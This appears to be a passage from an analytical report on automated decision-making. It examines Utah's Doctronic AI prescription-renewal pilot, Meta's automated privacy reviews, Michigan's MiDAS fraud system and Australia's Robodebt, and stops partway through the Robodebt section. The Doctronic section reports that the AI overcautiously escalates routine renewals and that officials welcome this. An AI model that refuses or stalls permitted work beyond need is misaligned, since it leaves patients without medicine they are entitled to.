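The economics blog post *Doc in a Box* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) called the results "very reasonable". Most of the disagreements were indeed on the cautious side, but the headline rates of 91% and 97% cover only the renewals the AI recommended. Across all 1,000 requests, the first doctor agreed with the AI in 848 (85%).

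The AI's sensitivity in recognising requests that needed a doctor depends on how a miss is defined. If the first doctor's view is the reference standard, 258 requests needed more information and the AI escalated 193 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If a recommended renewal counts as a miss only when both doctors wanted more information, the sensitivity is 90%. These misses are less serious than a missed eye disease, because a doctor may want another blood test even when a renewal would not harm the patient. But the software would still have sent pharmacies renewals that a doctor would have held back.

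### What the second doctor adds

The second doctor saw only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors accepted, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, they would have raised about 59 new objections. Both doctors would then have accepted only 83% of the recommended renewals. The agreement rate for the same software could therefore be 97%, 91% or 83%, depending on the rule for counting.

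Seeking a second opinion is sensible because doctors differ in how much information they want before renewing a medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second doctor disagreed with the first in most of the questioned cases, but wanted more information in about a third of them. First doctors had objected in 9% of all cases. If their objections had reflected only random differences in preference, second doctors would have repeated about 9% of them, and the share of cases that at least one doctor accepted would have been about 99% instead of 97%. Some of the objections evidently identified more doubtful cases.

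State officials draw a stronger conclusion in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair standard, since no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. To test whether the AI meets it, two doctors would have to judge the same random set of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answers.

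The published results do not come from such a test. Second doctors saw only disputed cases, where agreement between doctors was naturally low. Comparing their agreement rate in those cases with the AI's rate across all its recommendations would make the AI look better than it should. The slides include no figures for the comparison, so the board could not tell from them how officials had made it.

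Even a proper test would measure only how often people disagree with the AI, not how much each disagreement matters. An AI that disagrees with doctors about skin creams is safer than one that disagrees equally often about blood thinners. Doctronic rated its early disagreements on a published scale of medical risk and placed none above "minor-to-moderate". About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. But Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about, and a patient who reacts badly to a medicine may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of the company.

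### What 250 patients can establish

The refund shop's 250 error-free cases were consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%. Phase one provides less evidence about the most dangerous mistake, renewing a medicine the patient should no longer take. If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the AI recommends renewal for 72% of them, doctors check only 180 recommended renewals. Even if they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for those renewals is 1.7%.

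Phase one is large enough to expose a poor system. If 5% of the recommended renewals were clearly unsafe and doctors could recognise them, the chance of finding none in 180 would be about one in 10,000. But phase one could easily miss rare, serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, there is an 84% chance that phase one would contain no such case, and a 41% chance that phases one and two together would contain none.

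A sample of 250 patients is also too small to show much about individual medicines. If the patients were spread evenly over the list, each medicine would have one or two cases. Even a group of medicines with 28 patients and no observed errors could have a true error rate of about 10%. The agreement rates are imprecise too. With 180 recommended renewals, an observed rate of 91% is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%.

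The record may also come from software that Doctronic has since changed, whereas IDx froze its software before its trial. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations doctors thought overcautious. State officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said they were not in a hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget. A version that escalates less would probably also renew some prescriptions that doctors now want to review. The agreement lets Doctronic keep improving the software and does not restart the 250-patient review after a change.

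### What neither the AI nor the doctor could see

Doctors in phase one judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient does not mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, the AI may recommend renewing metformin, a diabetes medicine whose safety depends on kidney function. A doctor who reads the same answers may agree. Their agreement then counts as a success, even though both lacked the same fact. The refund shop's clerk and software likewise agreed when both used the wrong date.

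A critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, makes this point: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The critique, written at MIT, Stanford and other institutions, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system could read a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. Surescripts provides a record of medicines dispensed, but not of what has happened to the patient since.

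The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video appointment, and also considers leaving the pilot unchanged. It instead recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor, and document their reasons if they decline both.

The memorandum also argues that the approved list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart medicine, and according to Nonalgorithmic, patients need blood tests to use either one safely. The memorandum itself proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before it releases three medicines that prevent blood clots, and a blood test on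 file within 30 days of the first renewal of the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, from the list. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the memorandum's case for making health records optional.

### The argument from access

The memorandum is more convincing when it compares Doctronic with the ways people actually renew prescriptions, many of which involve little review. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew medicines for people whose earlier records they don't have. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of many medicines, typically for 30 days, without a new authorisation from the prescriber.

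Going without medicine is also dangerous. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A service that works at night and in several languages could help people who would otherwise run out of medicine.

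The AI office acknowledges that this comparison is limited, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. It also concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic is designed for.

The service's benefit depends on what its users would do without it. The AI would renew about 22 of every 1,000 requests against the judgment of two doctors. If 200 of the 1,000 patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, the benefit could easily outweigh that risk. If nearly all of them would have got a renewal from their own doctor a few days later, the service mostly saves them inconvenience. In its update after about three months, the AI office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

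The access argument supports offering the service more clearly than it supports removing the doctor's check. In phase one, a patient in a remote town can already request a renewal from home, without an appointment, and a Doctronic doctor approves it. Removing the doctor would save some time and money on each renewal. Those savings could matter if hundreds of thousands of people used the service, or if $4 did not cover the doctor's time, but the state could measure demand and the cost of the doctor's time before phase two. It could also ask patients, when they apply, whether they have a doctor and how many days' supply they have left.

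### The dispute over who decides

Utah's medical licensing board had no part in approving the pilot. Perrone reports that the board's head and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news coverage in January 2026. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote to the state calling for its immediate suspension because they were worried that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight.

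The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They pointed out that the board is only advisory, and objected that its members should have acted in a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

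The officials' main reason for refusing, that doctors are checking first, applies only to phase one, while the board members objected to what would happen once those checks stopped. The officials partly answered this objection by making phase two depend on the results of phase one. But the AI office would judge those results with no set standard for passing, and it would not need the board's consent.

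Each side has relevant expertise and a possible interest in the outcome. Perrone describes the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, although the state says several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that it adopted many of their suggestions. The AI office runs the waiver programme and has about 40 more health proposals to consider, so it has reason to want an early pilot to succeed. Doctors may want to keep control of prescribing, which is an argument against giving their board a veto. The state could still have shown the board the plan before January. Fierce Healthcare reports that the two bodies have since set up a joint working group.

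A state cannot waive federal law, and Doctronic remains subject to it under the agreement. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Unlike IDx-DR, Doctronic's service therefore has no approval other than Utah's waiver. Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania doctor interviewed for the article, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years before they are licensed.

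The waiver also makes it less clear who is liable for a harmful renewal. IDx's maker agreed to accept liability for its readings. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the company's terms of service included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The state's later slides list changes to the terms among improvements to the pilot.

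### The position in late 2026

The agreement's original twelve-month term ended in October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to twelve more months. The state has presumably granted that extension, because Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the pilot as still operating under an agreement of this kind.

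It is less clear whether phase two has begun, and so whether any patient has yet received a renewal that no doctor checked first. In July, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, with doctors checking the AI's work. In November, Nonalgorithmic described the phases but did not say which one the pilot was in.

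Nonalgorithmic also summarises company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% approval rate in the first results. Either the rate fell sharply, or the earlier figure left out requests that never reached a decision, for example because the patient gave up or wanted a medicine not on the list.

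The low volume would make phase three a weak safeguard. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is at most 67 a month, so a monthly sample of 5–10% would contain between three and seven. If one renewal in 20 were wrong, a sample of seven would still have a 70% chance of containing no errors. While the service is small, a fixed minimum number of cases each month would work better than a percentage.

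The state has begun an independent review of the results. According to Nonalgorithmic, it is using ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the renewals reviewed so far. If the reviewed cases came from the 600 or so that the AI completed, the rate is at least 2%. This review is a clear improvement on the phase-one results because the reviewers do not work for Doctronic, but they will miss the same hidden facts if they see only what the AI recorded. Following patients through their later pharmacy and hospital records would help to find those errors.

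Utah has approved more pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists projects by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the hospital group Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the programme. According to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and they have outside evaluators.

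On 24 November the AI office published draft legislation that would define "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic reports that the definition would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking after release, or having a clinician review too many cases to judge each one properly would not count. By this definition, phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot would have no meaningful review of the renewals that the AI approves. The draft would still permit such systems, but only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice. The legislature could consider the draft in 2027.

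## Meta's automation of its product risk reviews

In 2025, Meta began to replace most of its human reviews of new features with automated decisions. It did not need a regulator's permission, whereas Utah had to waive state law before Doctronic's software could renew a prescription without a doctor. A federal order requires Meta to review every new or changed product for privacy risks before launch, but it does not specify who or what must do the review.

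### One feature under the old and new processes

Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes the older process, in which a group of privacy specialists from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute went to senior executives and ultimately to the chief executive. A technical check later confirmed that engineers had made the agreed changes. Meta reviewed about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month and had already automated part of the work by reusing decisions from similar projects.

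On 31 May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). A product team now fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want advice, but they no longer review every project by default. Decisions for users in the European Union remain with Meta's Irish headquarters.

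Suppose an Instagram team wants to suggest new contacts to people who attended the same event, using location data the app already collects.

| Step | Human review | Questionnaire and instant decision |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the feature | The team fills in a form and reviewers ask questions | The team answers that the feature collects no new data, shares none with outside companies and is not aimed at children |
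| Finding the risks | A reviewer notices that it could introduce adult strangers to 14-year-olds | Software classes the feature as low-risk |
| Setting requirements | Exclude under-18s and ask everyone else to opt in | Provide an off switch and delete the location data after 30 days |
| Approving the launch | Reviewers agree once engineers have made the changes | The team confirms that it has met both requirements |

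This example assumes an alert reviewer and a poor questionnaire. A hurried reviewer might miss the danger, and a questionnaire would reveal it if it included a question about whether the feature could put adults in touch with minors. But someone has to think of that question before the feature comes up for review, while a reviewer can think of it after seeing the feature.

### Who decides that a project is low-risk

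Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This is exception review, so its safety depends on the risk class given to each project. Meta does not appear to have published the questionnaire or the rule that sets the class. Allyn and Bond also report that the company was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Some changes in these areas can be trivial, including changes to teenagers' accounts, but automating their review is consistent with Meta's statement only if the rule can distinguish them from dangerous ones.

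At 1,400 projects a month, Meta would review 16,800 a year. If it automated 90% of those reviews, 15,120 projects would get an instant decision. Suppose 336 of the 16,800 could cause serious harm and the sorting rule sends 80% of those to people. The other 67 get an instant decision. Better reviewers would not help with these 67, because no reviewer sees them. Yet 99.6% of the projects with instant decisions would belong in the low-risk class, so the rule would look very accurate by an ordinary measure. Companies that sort software changes by risk depend on their sorting rules in the same way.

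The team that wants to launch also answers the review questions. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not primarily evaluated on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Meta's progress update describes privacy as a core part of engineers' performance evaluations, but Allyn and Bond report that the company also evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. The process can fail even when a team answers every question truthfully, as the Instagram team in the example did. Teams may also learn which answers lead to a manual review.

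Meta can reduce this dependence by determining some answers from the software itself. *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* (Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, 2026), a conference talk by Meta engineers, reports that automated checks now verify roughly half of about 500 privacy requirements. A script can establish that a feature uses location data regardless of what the team wrote on the form, but it is much harder to write one that works out how a stranger might misuse the feature.

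A person outside the product team could also confirm each project's risk class. At 15 minutes each, 1,400 projects a month would take 350 hours, a little over two full-time jobs. These checkers might start approving everything, so Meta would need to test them with planted cases, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Even so, this would be little extra work for a company that says more than 3,000 of its people work primarily on privacy.

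### Does the federal order require a human reviewer?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued the order in April 2020 as part of a settlement in which Meta, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion. The *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review to assess a product's risks, its safeguards and whether users receive enough notice. The company must record the decision. If the product presents a "material risk", the company must also write a report on the data involved, the risks, the safeguards, and why it rejected any alternatives. Examples of material risk include completely new products, products directed to minors, products that involve health or biometric data, and material changes in how the company uses data.

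The Instagram feature might need such a report because it uses location data for a new purpose. That depends on whether the change is "material". The order gives examples of material changes but does not define the term. Meta makes this judgment first, so an error in the questionnaire could also keep the feature out of the detailed reports that senior people receive.

The order gives several people duties, mostly after individual decisions.

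| Who | Duty | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers, including the chief privacy officer for product | Report on reviews and certify that the privacy programme complies with the order | Every quarter |
| Chief executive | Certifies compliance along with those officers | Every quarter |
| Committee of independent directors | Receives briefings, meets the assessor, and approves the choice of officers and assessor | At least every quarter |
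| Outside assessor | Tests whether the programme works, without relying mainly on management's assertions | Every two years |

None of them has to examine a feature before it launches. The order mentions "manual reviews" only as one way of monitoring outside apps that receive users' data, and there it also requires automated scans. It could have required manual review of Meta's own products too, but does not. It does require Meta to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". The best reading is that the order does not require a human reviewer.

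The order still requires a real assessment. Safeguards must reflect how sensitive the data are and how likely harm is, and Meta must test their effectiveness at least once a year. An instant decision that overlooked obvious risks could therefore breach the order, even though automation itself does not. The order also covers only privacy, so it would not require Meta to review a change that spreads falsehoods if it involved no personal data.

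### Who could approve the change

Under the order, Meta may adjust its privacy programme "at any time" and needs no advance approval from the committee of independent directors, the assessor or the FTC. It must report any changes in writing to the chief executive and the committee at least once a year. In California, by contrast, a company needs a permit from the DMV before it can test a car without a driver.

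Michel Protti holds the product privacy post named in the order. In March 2025 he told staff that Meta was "empowering product teams", according to Allyn and Bond. He therefore promoted the change and, with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must also certify that the resulting programme complies. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Meta had already relaxed its privacy reviews in January 2025 by setting time limits and reducing privacy teams' influence. When employees asked whether this complied with the settlement, Andie Millan, a director of risk review, said she believed the changes would "push the bounds" of the agreement. "Mark wants to push on it a little bit," she added, according to a recording. Also in January 2025, Meta (2025) publicly reported that it was improving the "rigor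 and speed" of its reviews.

Millan's remark shows that someone responsible for the reviews thought the change came close to the legal limit, though it does not prove a breach. She may have misjudged what Zuckerberg wanted, but if she was right, both required signatories favoured the change they would have to certify. The main protection against that conflict of interest is the outside assessor, whom Meta cannot remove without a majority vote of the independent directors.

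### The job cuts and the claim of better results

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. In a memo, Protti told staff that replacing manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* reports that the technology now handled many routine decisions. The cuts make the automation harder to reverse, because Meta would have to hire and train reviewers to restore the old process.

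In a public account from March, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate, audit result or comparison with the old process. He writes that AI usually does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. This sounds like more human involvement than NPR described, but he does not say what share of decisions experts check or whether they check them before launch. He also calls manual processes "the fallback".

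Calling a review process "more accurate" requires a reference standard, which is harder to find for product risks than for eye disease. Experts may disagree about a risk, and a harm may not appear until millions of people have used the feature. Meta could still collect useful evidence by putting several hundred old projects, including some that later caused trouble, through the questionnaire and counting how many of the known problems the system found. Specialists could review a random sample of new projects without seeing the automated decision. Meta's privacy "red team", which tries to defeat the company's safeguards, could also submit flawed proposals to both the software and human reviewers.

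### Consistency and speed against context

Meta's case for automation is strongest when the requirement is clear. Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov compare traditional privacy review to asking programmers for screenshots to prove that their tests pass, when a computer could run the tests. If a feature must delete a user's data on request, a script can check this every time the code changes, whereas a screenshot reviewed before launch can't show whether deletion still works after the next update.

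Protti adds that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling out forms before a review could start. Meta now conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year under hundreds of data protection laws. Software can apply the same rule to every project, warn engineers while they are still writing code, and give specialists more time for difficult cases. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, though she also wanted human checks on it.

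Critics reply that the hardest part of a review is recognising what could go wrong. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, argues that this takes several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition would create higher risks. Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", since outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously. That criticism also applies to the old process, in which human reviewers approved many of those launches.

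These arguments support automating the checks on known requirements more than automating the search for risks. Meta could have automated the checks and kept a person involved in the search.

Meta also says it audits automated decisions on projects that no person assessed. If these audits happen after launch, Meta can withdraw a harmful feature but cannot undo the disclosure of someone's location to a stranger. A random 5% audit would include only three or four of the 67 misclassified projects in the earlier example. Auditors who read only the team's answers could also miss the same facts as the software, as Doctronic's doctors could.

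### Regulators' responses

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the automation itself. In the Molly Rose Foundation's letter *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), campaigners and experts asked the British regulator Ofcom to declare that mostly automated assessments would not normally meet the law's "suitable and sufficient" standard. Ofcom told The Guardian it was considering their concerns.

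British law requires platforms to assess risks, but they only have to submit the assessments if Ofcom formally asks, as Ofcom's *Meta's children risk assessments* explained in February 2026. Later that year, Ofcom's *Update tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* reported that every service Ofcom had written to except TikTok had agreed to notify it whenever they updated their assessments. These notifications could alert Ofcom to new features sooner, but the agreement does not specify how a company should produce its assessments.

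In the United States, the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, urged the FTC that October to use its oversight powers under the 2020 order. In February 2026, after the New York Times reported that Meta planned face recognition for its smart glasses, EPIC (2026) asked the FTC to keep the feature off the market. WIRED reported in June that Meta had already put much of the system into its Meta AI app without switching it on, and Meta then removed it. The order lists biometric products as material risks, so the feature would need a written report before Meta "implemented" it. The order does not define that word, and Meta could argue that dormant code does not count. The episode does not show whether Meta had reviewed the feature or what any review found.

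The FTC proposed stricter rules in 2023, before the automation. In its *Order to Show Cause*, the FTC asked Meta why the 2020 order should not be changed. The *Proposed Decision and Order* would make Meta list its product changes and explain why each did or did not merit a privacy review. For products with material risks, Meta would also have to evaluate the safeguards within 60 days of launch. These rules would not require a human reviewer either, but an assessor could use the list to look for changes that Meta had wrongly left out of review.

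The proposal is still in dispute. An appeals court returned the case to the federal judge who had approved the settlement, and Meta asked him to block the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reports that the government replied in April that the law lets the agency modify its own order. Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

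The outside assessor's published findings also predate the change. In 2021 the consulting firm Protiviti found that the programme's foundations were in place but wanted Meta to "fully establish and mature" independent standards and oversight, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Meta (2024) told the FTC that it had addressed all the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment supported its programme.

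Under the order, the assessment period covering most of the automated system's first two years ends in about April 2027, and the assessor then has 60 days to report. The order requires a separate statement on any safeguard Meta revised during the period, so the assessor will have to explain whether the new reviews work. The public may not see that explanation, because the FTC and the company redacted the specific weaknesses found in 2021 before releasing that report.

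## Fraud and debt decisions without caseworkers in Michigan and Australia

Outsiders can't tell how often Meta's automated reviews are wrong. There is much better evidence on the automated findings of unemployment fraud that Michigan made between October 2013 and August 2015, because state staff later re-examined more than 60,000 of them. Around the same time, Australia began a scheme known as Robodebt, which demanded money from welfare recipients until 2019. Both governments cut back caseworkers' checks and relied on people to object to wrong decisions.

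### How Michigan's software found fraud

*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to run on a 30-year-old mainframe, and a person had to review each fraud accusation. The agency replaced the mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly so that it could do without more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims.

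A consultant also recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" (quoted in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). Some of that reluctance was probably justified, because fraud in Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation and the penalty was up to four times the overpayment.

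The ruling describes how a typical case about unreported wages proceeded:

1. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the benefits people had claimed. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks.
2. If wages and benefits seemed to overlap, MiDAS flagged the claim and sent the person a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits.
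3. MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if the person did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same if they chose the answer "I needed the money" or said that someone else had filed the claim, even if they denied giving false information on purpose.
4. The software sent notices demanding repayment, the penalty and interest of 1% a month.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

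Staff could carry out most of these steps themselves, but they decided cases by the same rules.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. Those who had chosen paperless contact got an email telling them to check their online account, but it didn't mention fraud. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so many of these people no longer had a reason to check. It also kept sending letters to the same addresses after earlier ones had come back undelivered.

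The electrician Kevin Grifka first learned of a problem when Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded more than $12,000 from him. The software had spread his earnings over a whole quarter, including weeks when he was out of work. The agency took $9,000 from his tax refunds. His case is described in a May 2015 memo to the US Department of Labor, which is reprinted in a collection of seminar papers that also includes Gerdes (2016), *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*.

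The court's account of MiDAS mentions no test of its accuracy before launch, such as a trial on closed cases. The agency instead pointed to the fraud MiDAS was discovering. Charette reports that the number of suspects rose fivefold and that the agency's income from fraud findings and fines grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. More false accusations would also have raised these figures. The agency also had a financial interest in the result, since a 2011 law let it keep part of what it collected.

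The agency largely made the decision to automate itself. Its technology director led the project and staff teams drafted the forms, according to the appeals court's ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The US Department of Labor examined the process only after the agency had switched it off, and found in November 2015 that Michigan had broken federal law by determining intent without having staff assess it.

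### What people found when they re-examined the cases

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
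| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (about 44,100) |

An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In *Automated Stategraft*, the law professor Kohl applies that rate to all 60,000-plus findings, but the final review doesn't support this.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented many false findings, but it probably overstates their effect. Reviewers overturned every finding that relied on a person's failure to reply. Such findings were probably more common among the fully automated cases, which would give that group a higher error rate even if investigators had prevented no errors. Isolating the value of review would have required assigning similar cases at random to the software or to investigators.

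Investigators also got many cases wrong, often by accepting the same bad evidence as the software. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 of the partly human cases. Reviewers reversed 47.5% of them, and in 72% of the reversals the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. An investigator who treated averaged wages as proof could not correct the software's mistake. Banning averaged wages as proof would have prevented more errors in this group than adding another reviewer who accepted them, since reversals for all other reasons came to only 13% of the cases reviewed.

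People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. Most had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake owes $1,000, while a finding of fraud could raise the bill to $5,000. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so it may have cleared some people who had lied. The reversal rate therefore measures how often the agency couldn't prove fraud. Proof is the right standard for imposing a penalty, but the rate doesn't show how many people were innocent.

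### Why appeals did not stop MiDAS

Anyone accused of fraud could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the courts. According to the seminar papers published with Gerdes, the state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings appealed between October 2013 and March 2015. Michigan had no rule that halted the software once judges had rejected, say, half of a month's appealed findings. Such a rule would probably have stopped it early. The appeals system was also overloaded. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 cases in April 2015.

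Appeals also reached too few cases to protect most people. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that ended in an appeal, about 7% of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, counting only successful appeals as errors would have given an error rate of about 7%. Reviewers later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. A low appeal rate can mean that decisions are good or that people do not know about the decisions.

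Claimants, a union and a legal centre sued the state in April 2015, and the agency turned off automatic fraud findings that August. A settlement in February 2017 made the change binding. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff review all potential fraud cases, the agency sends notices by post as well as email, and collection waits until any appeal is over.

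The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can generally sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million in compensation for the harm, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people are sharing it, an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees. Kohl writes that if people had not appealed in time, the agency still treated the findings as final and kept collecting the money.

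The federal courts were less helpful to claimants. The district judge found strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people basic due process, but refused to let about 67,000 of them sue as one group because the system had failed them in different ways. In 2023 the appeals court granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether these protections were adequate, but granted immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that they were inadequate.

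### How averaging created debts in Australia

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often show only what an employer paid over a year. Before 2015, officers at the Department of Human Services who found a discrepancy would usually seek payslips or employers' records before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they could not produce evidence, it divided their annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as their fortnightly earnings. From 2016, an online system did most of this without an officer.

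Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, A$26,000 in all, and claims no benefits while she is working. For the other 16 fortnights she has no work and correctly receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified version of the rules, a person can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
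|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 16 fortnights | A$9,600 | A$2,400 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$7,200 |

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$7,920. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits would have the same annual income as the fruit picker, and so the same calculated debt.

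She would need payslips to clear herself. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so she might have to get them from a farm that had since closed. The department could legally demand records from employers, but she could not. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explains in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

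A discrepancy in annual income is still a reasonable way to choose whose records to check. The Michigan judge similarly accepted averaged wages as a reason to investigate, but not as the only evidence of fraud. In both places, officials decided cases using a method for selecting which ones to investigate.

### Who approved Robodebt and why it lasted

The Department of Human Services set out the plan in an internal minute in June 2014. In November, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Human Services received this advice at the time.

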